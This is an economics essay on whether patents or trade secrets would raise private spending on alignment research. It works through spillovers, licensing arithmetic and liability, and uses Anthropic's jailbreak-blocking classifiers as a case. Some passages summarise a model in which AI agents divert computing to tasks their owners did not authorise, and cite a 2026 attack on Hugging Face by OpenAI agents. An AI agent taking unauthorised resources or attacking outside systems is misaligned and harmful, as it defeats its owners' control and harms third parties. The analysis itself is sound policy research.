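# Would exclusive rights raise private investment in alignment research?

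## Why developers may spend too little on alignment research

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Developers here are companies that train AI models, chiefly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The research produces safety methods that developers can apply to their own systems. Some methods change the model itself, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Others check the model's output and block harmful parts.

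Safety methods tend to be expensive to find and cheap to copy. A developer that pays to find one may therefore capture little of its value and spend less on the search than everyone else would want. One proposed remedy is to let developers own their methods, through patents or secrecy, so they can earn a return that funds more research. The patent system rests on the same reasoning, and economists have long disagreed about how well it works. Alignment research adds a complication because many people who benefit from it never buy anything from a developer.

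### One safety method and what it cost

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a classifier to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifier is a smaller AI model that sorts text into acceptable and harmful. Anthropic's researchers write rules on what counts as harmful, generate artificial conversations that follow or break those rules, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

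Those figures made the filter awkward to use in a commercial product, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents the team's successor to it. The new system runs a check on every conversation that takes very little compute, because it uses signals the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go to a second classifier that needs more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as the team's intermediate design, which ran the more demanding kind of classifier on everything. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and none found a single technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the researchers write that no defence is perfectly robust.

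A filter like this controls what reaches the user more than what the model aims at, so it is near the edge of alignment research, but its economics are ordinary. Much of the effort went into learning which designs fail. The resulting recipe was short enough for a paper, and Anthropic published it.

### Why the value escapes

Any number of developers can use the same alignment method at once, whereas a chip running one developer's filter cannot run a rival's at the same time. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that if knowledge costs nothing to pass on, it is best to give it to everyone free. But if it is free, nobody has a reason to pay for the research.

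Selling the knowledge is also hard. Arrow points out that without legal protection, any one buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so end the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. An inventor who only uses the idea in-house still reveals some of it through that use, and employees who change jobs take more of it with them.

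Copying an invention is cheap but not free. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, an analysis of environmental technology, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) stress that a firm adopting someone else's invention must learn about it, buy equipment and adapt it to its own circumstances. A rival that wanted Anthropic's filter would have to produce its own training conversations, fit the low-compute first check to its own model and pay for the computing. But it could skip the designs that testers had already broken. That saving is a spillover, meaning value from research that goes to people who did not pay for it. The share of an invention's value that the inventor captures is called its appropriability. Jaffe and colleagues expect inventors to capture only a fraction of the value, sometimes a very small one.

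The lost value goes partly to rival developers and partly to the general public. When a filter stops someone from getting help with a weapon, the possible victims benefit but pay Anthropic nothing. Harm from an unsafe AI system to people who neither made nor bought it is called external harm, and a method that prevents it creates value that no customer pays for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the industry's market failures. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the report gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear the harm.

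Firms that develop pollution controls lose value in the same two ways. A firm that invents a cleaner process loses part of the value to imitators and another part to the people downwind who breathe better air. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that such technology is "doubly underprovided by markets". The two losses need different remedies. Stopping imitation would not make the people downwind pay for cleaner air. A tax on emissions gives firms a reason to want the cleaner process, but it does not prevent imitation.

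*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models the harm that firms' AI investments can cause to others. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task the owner did not authorise. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the more likely a loss that hits everybody. Each owner is too small to change that probability noticeably, so he treats it as fixed and ignores the risk that his own investment adds for others. As a real case of agents harming outside firms, Pinter cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents belonging to OpenAI.

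Not all of Pinter's results favour more spending on safety. When every firm in the model pays for more checking of its agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the reduction in diversion. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking does raise welfare. Pinter got his parameter values by asking AI models for plausible ones, and their central estimates imply little diversion for now, so the model is better evidence for the mechanism than for its present size.

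### Where the shortfall is likely to be largest

Plenty of alignment work pays for itself. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment matters commercially as well as for safety, because a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of chatbots that state invented facts. Such errors keep banks and other cautious customers away, and a developer that fixed them would win a large advantage, so competition pushes developers to try. Competition gives developers less reason to work on preventing rare catastrophes, because a developer that makes one slightly less likely cannot easily show this to customers, while its rivals spend on capabilities that customers can see.

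The same paper distinguishes refining existing methods from exploring new ones. Developers have repeatedly improved training on human ratings because each improvement goes straight into a product. Entirely new approaches require heavy spending before anyone knows whether they work, and their results spill over to other firms most easily. Arrow had similarly argued that basic research in general is likely to have commercial value for the firm that does it only if other firms cannot use the results.

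Total spending may not be too low. Companies racing for the same prize may overspend on research, since each counts the business it takes from the others as a gain. Jaffe and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that spillovers outweigh it in the empirical work they rely on. That work covers research in general, and a race between AI developers could easily lead to too much research on capabilities and too little on safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also notes that the values of staff and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their commercial incentives suggest, and that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important founding motive for all three leading developers of the time.

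There is little direct evidence that developers spend too little on alignment research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question included biased AI among its examples of safety research, the same share wanted more priority but fewer wanted much more, and the paper presents this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey did not measure spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows that companies can underinvest in a model of an AI provider and its business customers, but the model excludes catastrophic risks.

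### What it means to own a safety method

An exclusive right is a legal or practical power to stop others from using an invention. One kind is a patent, a temporary legal right that the state grants in return for publishing the invention. Because rivals can then read how the invention works, the owner must rely on the courts to stop them from using it before the patent expires.

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects, with no fixed term, for as long as its owner keeps it secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers methods, processes and computer code if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret and they have economic value because others do not generally know them. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, adds that facts an employee has merely memorised may qualify, which gives employers some hold over the departing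 staff who worried Arrow. Publication ends the protection, so Anthropic can no longer claim what it published about its filter as a trade secret, though details it held back may still qualify.

Patents and trade secrets have different effects on diffusion, the spread of a method to developers other than its inventor. Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property* argues that patents lead to diffusion through disclosure, while trade secrets lead to concentration through control. This somewhat overstates how much patents help diffusion. Rivals can read a patent as soon as it is published, but they may need permission to use the method, and the owner may refuse or charge a great deal. However, owners don't have to enforce their rights. *Who owns AI* (2020) found that leading AI developers commonly collected patents while sharing their research openly.

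Developers can also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to revenue. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that publishing some work on resistance to attack may teach attackers how to defeat it. A developer may withhold a filter's details to protect the filter, and an outsider counting secret methods could not tell whether the developer was doing that or protecting its lead over competitors.

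### The claim in three links

The case for exclusive rights is that they would raise private investment in alignment research, and raise it by enough to be worth having. That is a chain of three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. The right lets the developer capture more of the value of its safety methods.
2. The developer responds by doing more alignment work, and does not simply take a higher profit.
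3. The added work is worth more than what society loses when other developers cannot use the methods.

An exclusive right helps a developer capture more of a method's value only if the developer can keep others from using the method and someone will pay for access. Arrow thought legal rights could only ever be a partial barrier, because it is so hard to separate one piece of information from a similar one. If a developer patented a way of screening conversations in two stages, a rival might also use two stages but with a different kind of first check, and a court would have to decide whether that was the same invention. The bigger limit is that the owner can charge other developers only up to what the method is worth to them. If they do not bear the external harm that the method prevents, preventing it adds nothing to the price they will accept. A patent can therefore reduce the value that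 goes to rivals without payment, but the public still receives about as much uncompensated value as before.

More royalty income would not necessarily lead to more alignment work. A company can spend royalties from an existing method on anything, and a profit-seeking company will spend them where an additional dollar earns the most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that this means adding data and computing power, which improves models so reliably that research money tends to return there when a safety problem proves hard to solve. Exclusive rights would change this choice only if developers expected their next safety method to earn royalties too. The income itself could still help, however. Outside investors know less about a research project than the people running it and, as Jaffe and colleagues explain, ask for a premium to fund it. Royalties from earlier methods could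 pay for projects that these investors would turn down.

If exclusive rights keep a developer from using a safety method, it may run a less safe system, and strangers bear part of the consequences. In most industries the loss falls mainly on buyers, who put up with worse paint, for example, when a patent keeps a better one from them. Restricting a method also hinders later research, because in Arrow's account earlier information is the main ingredient of new invention apart from talent, and its value for that purpose is easy to underestimate. But a method that would never have existed without the exclusive right is a gain even if only one developer uses it. The loss arises on methods that developers would have produced and shared anyway, so the balance depends on how many methods fall into each group and how long the exclusion lasts.

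Nobody appears to have measured any of this for alignment research, and the evidence is poor even for invention in general. In *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, Williams (2017) lists three effects we would need to know: how publishing patents affects research, how stronger patents affect investment in new technologies, and how patents on existing technologies affect the work that builds on them. She finds "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on the second that would settle whether longer or broader patents encourage research, in a passage quoted by the legal review site Jotwell.

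The remaining evidence is indirect. Economic models can show under which assumptions the benefits of an exclusive right exceed its costs. Statutes and company surveys help show how much protection firms get from patents and from secrecy. Natural experiments, where an accident of law or history protected one group of inventions and left a similar group open, come closest to measuring the effect on later research, though in fields such as medicine. Other evidence comes from a few safety inventions that their owners sold under patent, and from what AI developers already choose to fund and give away.

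## The patent tradeoff worked through with numbers

An exclusive right funds research by letting the inventor charge for the results, but any charge turns some users away. Arrow thought this was unavoidable in a market economy, where companies finance invention by turning its results into property. The better they do this, the less everyone else uses the results. He also expected companies to spend too little on research because it is risky, and a patent does not reduce that risk.

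Gallini (2002), in *The Economics of Patents*, adds two more drawbacks. Patent owners may hold up later research on related inventions, and infringement disputes end in expensive court cases. She also gives the usual reply that licensing may restore much of the use that patents prevent.

William Nordhaus, in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969), worked out how long a patent should last given that it both encourages invention and restricts use. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate his answer in a short model. A company takes on a research project only if

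p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, t is the length of the patent in years, T is the number of years the invention stays useful, π is the yearly profit while nobody else may copy it, and c is the cost of the research. The term min(t, T) means whichever of the two periods is shorter. A longer patent brings in projects that had just failed this test, and society gains their value. It also prolongs the high price on every invention that companies would have produced under the shorter patent. The best length is the one at which another year would add exactly as much value in new inventions as it would destroy by restricting the others.

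### Ten developers and one method

A made-up case shows how large these effects can be. Ten developers could use a new safety method, which stays useful for four years. The method is worth $10m a year to the developer that gains most from it, $9m to the next, and so on down to $1m. These values count only the developer's own gains, for example from sales to cautious customers. Each developer that uses the method also prevents $5m of harm a year to outsiders, and nobody pays it for this. Money is worth less the later it arrives, so at a discount rate of 10%, $1m a year for four years is worth $3.17m today. Copying is instant and free. The developer that values the method most is the one considering doing the research.

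Without an exclusive right, the other nine copy the method and the inventor earns only about $32m from its own use ($10m × 3.17). It will do the research if the research costs less than that.

With a patent it can also sell licences. Suppose it must charge everyone the same yearly fee. At $6m, four other developers buy and it collects $24m. At $5m, five buy and it collects $25m. At $4m, six buy and it again collects $24m. So it charges $5m, adds the $10m from its own use, and earns $35m a year, or $111m over the life of the method.

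Methods that cost less than $32m are therefore developed with or without the patent. Those that cost between $32m and $111m need the patent, unless somebody finances them for another reason. Those that cost more are not developed even with the patent.

The four developers that value the method at $4m or less won't pay the $5m fee. The other six gain $45m a year and spare outsiders $30m, a total of $75m. If the method were free, all ten developers would use it, gaining $55m and sparing outsiders $50m, a total of $105m. The patent therefore costs $30m a year, of which $20m falls on outsiders who take no part in the bargaining over licences. Over four years, the loss comes to $95m for each method that developers would have produced anyway.

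The patent also leaves much of the shortfall in place. A method that costs $150m to develop would be worth $238m over four years even if only the six licensees used it, but the inventor would collect only $111m and so would not develop it. If the research has an even chance of failing, expected earnings halve, and the most the inventor could spend without expecting a loss falls to about $55m. Arrow thought that only large corporations could reduce the problem of risk privately, by running many small projects at once so that the successes cover the failures. The largest AI developers can do that more easily than a small safety company.

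A company that trains no models of its own would gain most from a patent, because its only use for the method is to sell it. In this example, it earns about $95m with a patent and nothing without one. Patents could therefore bring in a new kind of inventor as well as a new kind of project, which is easy to miss when considering only the largest developers.

### The chance that someone pays anyway

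Suppose a method costs $60m to research, more than the inventor can recover from its own use of the method. With a patent, the method is certain to be invented and six developers use it. Its value over four years, less the research cost, is $178m. Without a patent, it is invented only if someone funds the research for another reason, but then all ten developers use it and the net value is $273m. The patent is the better policy if the chance of that other funding is below 178/273, or about 65%.

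The threshold depends on how much harm to outsiders the method prevents. It would be 72% if the method prevented none, and it is 65% at $5m per user and 62% at $20m. As the harm grows further, the threshold approaches 60%, because the developers' gains and the research costs become negligible by comparison. The result then depends only on how many developers use the method, which is six for certain with a patent and possibly ten without one. So more severe harm is not by itself a reason to prefer the patent, since it increases both the loss if the method is never developed and the loss from each developer the patent excludes.

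The limit is the share of preventable harm that comes from developers who get access, which is 60% only because each developer in the example does the same harm. If harm rose in proportion to how much a developer values the method, the six users would account for 82% of it and the case for the patent would be much stronger. This could happen if the largest companies ran the most dangerous systems and also had the most to lose from accidents. If the ranking were reversed, with the least interested developers doing the most harm, the six would account for only 38%. This could also happen, since careless developers may well be the ones that will not pay $5m for safety.

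Other funding could come from non-profit sources or from the developers themselves. Arrow concluded that the best allocation of research would require financing by a government or some other body that does not judge by profit, and he pointed out that universities, governments and private donors already paid for most basic research. The ten developers could also share the cost. Together they would gain $174m from the $60m method, so each could pay in proportion to its gain and still come out well ahead. But each would do better still if the other nine paid, which is the usual reason such arrangements fail.

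The inventor may also need less help than the example assumes, because copying takes time. Scherer (2015), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, criticizes Nordhaus for assuming that patents are the only barrier to copying. Rivals need time to notice that an invention is valuable and then to reproduce it. The first company to sell it often keeps a reputation for quality, learns to produce it more cheaply and may keep some details secret. The inventor of the $60m method is $28m short, so a head start that brought in $28m of extra business would close the gap without a patent. Whether a safety method would bring in that much depends on what customers will pay for.

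Scherer cites Edwin Mansfield's 1986 survey of 100 American companies, which found that about 14% of the inventions they introduced would not have been developed without patents. If that share held for a hundred methods like this one, the patent would add 14 methods worth about $2.5bn and restrict 86 others at a cost of about $8.2bn. The 14% figure may not apply here, because the survey covered industries unlike AI and its average includes many cheap inventions that needed no protection. At these values, the patent does more harm than good if more than about 65 of the 100 methods would have been developed without it.

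### How long the right should last

A shorter patent reduces both the inventor's reward and the loss from restricted use. In the example, if protection ends after two years, the inventor collects fees for those two years and everyone uses the method free for the other two.

| Years of protection | Most expensive method it pays for | Value lost on a method that would exist anyway | A $60m method: the patent is better if the chance of other funding is below |
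|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32m | none | (inventor does not start) |
| 1 | $54m | $27m | (inventor does not start) |
| 2 | $75m | $52m | 81% |
| 3 | $94m | $75m | 73% |
| 4 | $111m | $95m | 65% |

For the $60m method, a two-year patent is better than a four-year one because two years is enough to make the project worth starting, and the other two would only exclude others from the method. Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, proposed setting a separate term for each invention, just long enough to make the project worth starting. Here that would be between one and two years. But a patent office would have to know the cost of the research and its chance of success, and applicants would have an incentive to overstate the cost and understate the chance of success.

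If all methods get the same patent term, Nordhaus's calculation applies again. Lengthening the term from two years to three makes it worthwhile to develop methods costing between $75m and $94m, each worth about $174m after its costs. The extra year also takes about $23m off the value of each method that would have been developed with a two-year patent. The third year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the number of methods by at least 13%.

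Budish and colleagues review studies of a Japanese reform in 1988, of drug patents in 26 countries, and of major changes in patent policy in 60 countries over 150 years. None found that stronger patents raised research by domestic companies. These findings are inconclusive because companies often invent for a world market, so a change in one country's law may barely alter what they can earn. A study of a change in American patent terms found a very large rise in patent applications, but many applicants seem to have shifted their filing dates. Budish and colleagues also make a rough estimate from cancer drugs, whose patents run during trials, so drugs with quicker trials have longer protection on the market. They estimate that each added year of protection raises research by 7–24%, on the strong assumption that quicker trials attract more investment only because of patents. The 13% needed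 in the example lies inside that range.

A patent's legal term may hardly matter for AI safety methods. Patents commonly last 20 years from filing, but the min(t, T) in the formula means that years beyond an invention's useful life neither reward the inventor nor exclude anyone. If a method is obsolete after four years, cutting the term from 20 years to 10 changes nothing. A government that wanted to adjust the reward would have to change something else, such as how soon the right takes effect, how much it covers or what the owner may charge.

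Budish and colleagues reason that terms should be shorter in fields where companies would produce most inventions anyway, and they suggest that software is likely such a field compared with drugs. They also suggest longer terms for preventing disease than for treating it, if companies capture less of the value of prevention. Alignment research fits both descriptions, since much of it is software and much of its value goes to people who never pay. But their argument for protecting prevention is strongest where a high price excludes few people, and in the ten-developer example it excludes four users out of ten.

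### A separate price for each buyer

Some developers are excluded in the example only because the inventor charges everyone the same fee. If the inventor could instead charge each developer exactly what the method is worth to it (for example, $9m to one, $8m to another and $1m to the last), all ten would use it. Outsiders would avoid the full $50m of harm a year, and the total annual benefit would be $105m, the same as under free use. The inventor would collect the developers' entire gain of $55m a year, or $174m over four years after discounting, and could pay for research costing up to that amount. For the $60m method, the patent would then be better than no patent unless other funding was certain.

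Arrow's analysis of royalties gives a practical version of this. He considered an invention that lowers the unit cost of a good and is licensed to many competing firms. The inventor can charge a royalty per unit equal to the saving. If the saving is moderate, firms produce as much as before at the same price, and the inventor receives the entire benefit. No firm drops out, because those that produce little pay little. A developer with a conversation filter could charge by the conversation. If the developers in the example differ only in their traffic, and the one that values the filter at $1m handles a billion conversations a year, a fee of a tenth of a cent per conversation collects from each developer exactly what it gains.

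Values will rarely follow traffic that closely. A bank's chatbot and a game may handle the same number of conversations and gain very different amounts from a filter, and the inventor would have to learn those amounts from buyers who have reason to understate them. The inventor can still earn more than it would from a single fee by sorting buyers into rough groups. If it can tell large developers from small ones, it might charge $7m to the three other developers that value the method most and $3m to the rest. It would then collect $33m in fees and lose only the two smallest buyers. The threshold for the $60m method rises from 65% to 85%.

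The same freedom would let the inventor refuse to sell. Being the only developer with a good safety method may win customers from rivals, and if that business is worth more than the $25m a year in fees, a profit-seeking inventor will keep the method to itself. With only one company using it, the method yields $15m a year, or $48m over four years, which is less than the $60m it cost. The inventor's extra profit comes largely from its rivals' lost sales, so it adds little to the total. Society would then be better off without the research, and the patent would not be worthwhile even if the research had no chance of being funded another way.

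Separate prices also fail to pay the inventor for the benefit to outsiders. At full use the method is worth $333m over four years, but the inventor can collect at most $174m from developers. Methods that cost between those amounts are worth producing, but no patent would make them profitable. Regulation or liability that made developers bear the harm they cause might close this gap, because developers would then value the method more and the owner could charge more for it.

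### When the next method builds on the first

So far this section has treated each method as a separate invention, a simplification that Nordhaus's model makes and Budish and colleagues keep. But safety methods often develop in steps, as Anthropic's second filter grew out of what its team learned from the first. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, noted that most economic work on patents had considered innovations in isolation and so ignored what early innovators give to later ones. When inventions build on each other, the law has to reward the first inventor for making the later work possible and leave the later inventor enough to make improvements worth pursuing, with both rewards coming out of the same earnings.

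Suppose a second developer sees how to build a new method on the patented one, and would earn $111m from it by the same route as before. Its research will cost either $20m or $80m, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. If it needs no permission, it goes ahead in either case. If it needs a licence, the owner of the first patent sets a fee. The developer would accept a fee of $31m in either case, but a fee of $91m only if its research costs $20m. Asking for $91m still earns the owner more on average, $45.5m, so the owner asks for that. Half the time, when the research would cost $80m, the second method is therefore never developed, although everyone together would have gained $158m from it after paying for the research.

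Defenders of patents reply that an owner has every reason to license work that is worth doing. In this case the owner does want to license, and the trouble is that it has to guess. If it knew the cost, it would ask for $31m or $91m as appropriate and the research would always happen. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, build their case against strong patents on this kind of ignorance. In their model the owner declines to lower its fee for a rival with expensive research when

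q(p₂ − p₁)(v + W) < c

where q is the chance that the rival's research is expensive, p₁ is the chance of the next invention if only one company works on it, p₂ is the chance if both do, v is the value of that invention, W is the value of those that may follow, and c is the cost of the expensive research. The left side is what the owner can expect to gain from a second team's efforts. The right side is the fee income it gives up, because it must offer the lower fee to a cheap rival too. When q is small the owner ignores the expensive rivals. In the dollar example, it would switch to the lower fee once expensive projects made up about two-thirds of the total.

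A later inventor is worse off if it waits until the new method exists to ask for a licence. By then it has spent its money, and the patent owner can demand almost everything the new method earns. A developer considering an $80m project would foresee this and not begin.

Bessen and Maskin first model a single invention and find that patents usually raise welfare. Protection lets the inventor cover its costs, and it gives a second company a reason to do its own research instead of waiting to copy. That second effort has value if the two companies try different approaches. If two independent teams each have an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is three in four. Patents can draw too many companies into the race, but the gains outweigh that waste as long as very valuable inventions are not much rarer than modest ones. Under the same condition, the result reverses when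 each invention builds on the last. Copying the current invention gives a rival the knowledge it needs to attempt the next one, whereas a patent may stop it from trying. An inventor may even profit from its imitators, since it gets a share of later advances that it would not have made alone.

An owner's claim on later work can also increase investment in the first method. In the dollar example it adds an expected $45.5m to what the first inventor earns, so the most expensive first method that a patent will support rises from $111m to about $156m. Without the follow-on fee, a first method costing $130m would not be developed, and neither would the second. For the $60m method the claim only does harm, because a patent would support that method without the fee. Counting the second method, and supposing that its inventor can still patent it, the threshold for other funding falls from 65% to 62%.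 The drop is modest because the patent also guarantees that there is a first method to build on. If each new method in a longer sequence needed a licence on the same terms, the second would appear half the time, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth one time in eight.

How far the result carries over to alignment research depends on how much an inventor can still earn after being copied. Bessen and Maskin assume that copying takes investment or time, so the inventor keeps a share of the market. They accept that some protection would be essential if imitators could quickly drive the inventor's revenue to zero. They also assume that a patent holder captures the full social value of its invention. A developer of safety methods cannot, because most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Its share of the value of later advances may therefore be too small to make up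 for being copied today. The problem of the ill-informed licensor remains, however, and may be acute where developers work on unreleased models and know little about one another's costs.

They suggest a compromise of narrow protection that blocks plain copies but lets companies make similar products that add something. For the $60m method, such a patent would still bring in $111m, and the second developer would go ahead at either cost. The threshold for other funding would rise to 79%. This holds only if the new method adds to the old one. If it replaced the old method, the first inventor's licensees would leave, and a developer who expected this might not fund the first method.

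## Who would pay for a safety method, and how much

A patent lets its owner charge for a method but does not create demand for it. The revenue that exclusive rights could bring to alignment research therefore depends on how much the companies buying its methods value safety.

### What buyers gain from safety

Suppose a bank runs a customer chatbot that sometimes invents repayment rules. Staff have to correct the mistakes, the bank may owe refunds, and a regulator may fine it. A safety method would save the bank $2m a year in such costs. It would also save people outside the bank $20m a year, because criminals could no longer use the chatbot to write convincing frauds. The bank will pay at most $2m a year for the method. If a court made it pay for half of the outsiders' losses, it would pay up to $12m, and the same patent on the method would be worth more.

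Liability creates less demand for preventing catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100bn of damage, the expected harm is $100m a year. A company worth $5bn stands to lose only $5m a year on average, so even if courts worked perfectly, it would ignore 95% of the harm when deciding how much to pay for prevention.

Developers have some commercial reason to make systems safe if the market demands safety or they fear costly regulation, though fierce competition may weaken that reason, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Accidents that make the news can raise what customers will pay for safety, but only after the harm has occurred.

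### One provider and its client firms

Tsoy works out how much of the demand for reliability reaches the company that trains a language model. In Tsoy's economic model, one provider offers a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The language model lowers each firm's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the firm then loses reputation or pays a penalty. In the main version of the economic model, the provider bears none of these losses.

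The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do, measured in training examples. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for access, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. The cost of accidents per unit sold is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the number of examples the provider collects, k is the number the firm adds, b is the penalty for having too little training, and β describes how quickly more training prevents accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own.

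Tsoy solves this backwards from the last move. Each firm has a target for total training, the point where one more example would cost as much as it saves. The firm adds whatever training is still needed after the provider's, or none if the provider has already done enough.

The fee covers the provider's cost of running the model plus a share of the firm's gain from using it. That share depends on the provider's bargaining power, which Tsoy writes as φ. If extra training would be worth $1m to each of ten firms and the provider can get 40% of any gain, it collects $4m more in fees. It will do the training only if the training costs less than $4m, although the firms together would gain $10m. The firms would do better to pool their money and pay for the training, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already invested, so the provider may invest too little.

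By contrast, Tsoy finds that the client firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. But competition also shrinks their profits, which leaves them less to invest. Total training can therefore fall when another firm joins a market that has only a few, or when very different products become slightly more alike.

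Tsoy proves that the provider's investment never falls as its bargaining power rises. In the example, a provider that could get 80% of the gain would do training that cost up to $8m. Investment can fall short by more than the provider's share suggests. When firms pay by subscription and still do some of their own training, the provider collects roughly a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the examples that would be best for the whole industry, where φ is its share of the gain. If ρ is one half, a provider that gets half of the gain collects only 25% of those examples, and one that gets 75% collects 56%.

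The paper doesn't model patents, so treating an exclusive right as extra bargaining power is an interpretation. On that interpretation, the right leads the provider to spend more on safety, but the travel agencies' chatbots may be no safer. Until the provider's training exceeds the firms' target, each firm cuts its own training to match, so the total stays the same. Society still gains, because the provider does once what ten firms would have done separately. The provider is more likely to exceed the target if it has many clients, since each pays for the same work.

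The right could also raise fees by taking away clients' alternatives. Tsoy considers firms that can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A better alternative lowers the provider's fees but not its safety investment, because it reduces the provider's total earnings without changing the reward for one more example. By the same reasoning, a right that only removed a competitor would raise fees without adding safety work.

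But the competitors in that extension do their own training. If a competitor instead copied every improvement immediately, each one would make the clients' alternative better by the same amount, and the provider could charge nothing extra for it. A right that stopped the copying would restore the provider's reward to the share φ. This would increase the provider's incentive to invest, but it would still invest too little, since φ is less than 1.

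In Tsoy's economic model, a provider earns more and invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token (a small unit of text). A per-token fee raises the client's cost for each sale, so the client sells less. This weakens the case for charging by the conversation, at least where the buyers are firms competing for the same customers.

All of this applies to errors that become rarer as someone collects more examples. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, so demand in the model corresponds to the bank's $2m and includes none of the $20m.

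### Fines, standards and subsidies

Unlike a patent, a fine makes a company pay for the harm it causes outsiders. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise the firms' target for training, and the provider can charge more for helping them reach it. Higher fines also reduce profit, which may slow the adoption of AI. Fines and exclusive rights can work together. If every developer in the ten-developer example had to pay for the $5m of yearly harm it could have prevented, a patent would support methods costing up to about $225m, rather than $111m.

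If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the client firms to the provider, the amount of training stays the same because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability increases safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business smaller, and safety work can fall.

A minimum standard can force companies to do safety work that nobody would buy. Tsoy finds that a standard for the client firms has no effect if it is below their own target. If it is above the target, the firms do more and the provider does at least as much as before. A standard for the provider has a weaker effect because the firms respond by cutting their own training, and the total rises only if the standard exceeds what the firms would have chosen themselves. A very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market or lead the firms to do without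 AI.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model one general provider and one specialist firm and find that a weak standard can even reduce safety. Tsoy does not find this and attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and to the absence of competition and bargaining over fees. Both models assume that a regulator can set and enforce a standard, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. That is a bigger assumption for catastrophes than for bad travel advice, because an inspector can count wrong answers but has no record of catastrophes to check.

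Subsidies raise both profits and safety work, but who should receive them depends on who does the training. While the client firms still do some of it, a subsidy to the provider only replaces the firms' work with the provider's, so the regulator has to subsidise the firms to raise the total. Once the provider does all the training, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the participants, in which case the firms would jointly pay for work that none of them would pay for alone.

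Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in its 2025 memo *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a subsidy of this kind for the United States. Companies would receive a tax credit of 25% for qualifying research if their spending exceeded the previous year's. They would have to publish the findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how they manage risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The publication rule conflicts with secrecy, but as written it would let a company patent what it published.

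The memo leaves open whether the credit covers all the spending of a company that passes the test or only the increase. A developer that raises its safety budget from $100m to $160m would receive $40m in the first case and $15m in the second. If only the increase counts, a developer whose budget grows every year has little reason to spend an extra dollar now. The dollar adds 25 cents to this year's credit, but it also raises next year's baseline and so cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10%, the net gain is about two cents.

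Unlike a patent, the credit pays for research whether or not anyone will buy the result, so it could support work on harms to outsiders. But the developer still pays at least three quarters of the cost, so the credit helps most with projects that were already close to profitable. ARI's list of qualifying research also includes data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, and a company could classify ordinary product work under those headings.

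### Rival developers as buyers

The other possible customers for a safety method are rival developers. How much they would pay depends on what would happen to them without it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a simple race in which two teams split a market each round in proportion to their speed. Safe work is slower and costs more. If the market is worth $10m a round, safety costs $1m and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, then a team facing a safe rival earns $4m by being safe and $6m by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns $3m by being safe and $5m by being unsafe. Unsafe work therefore earns more whatever the rival does, before counting the risk of an accident.

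Suppose one team patents a way to work safely at full speed and no extra cost, which goes beyond anything in the paper. Its unsafe rival still earns $5m a round. With a licence the rival would earn $5m minus the fee, so it will pay no more than its own accidents would have cost it. The patent also gives the owner no lead, because the rival was already working at full speed.

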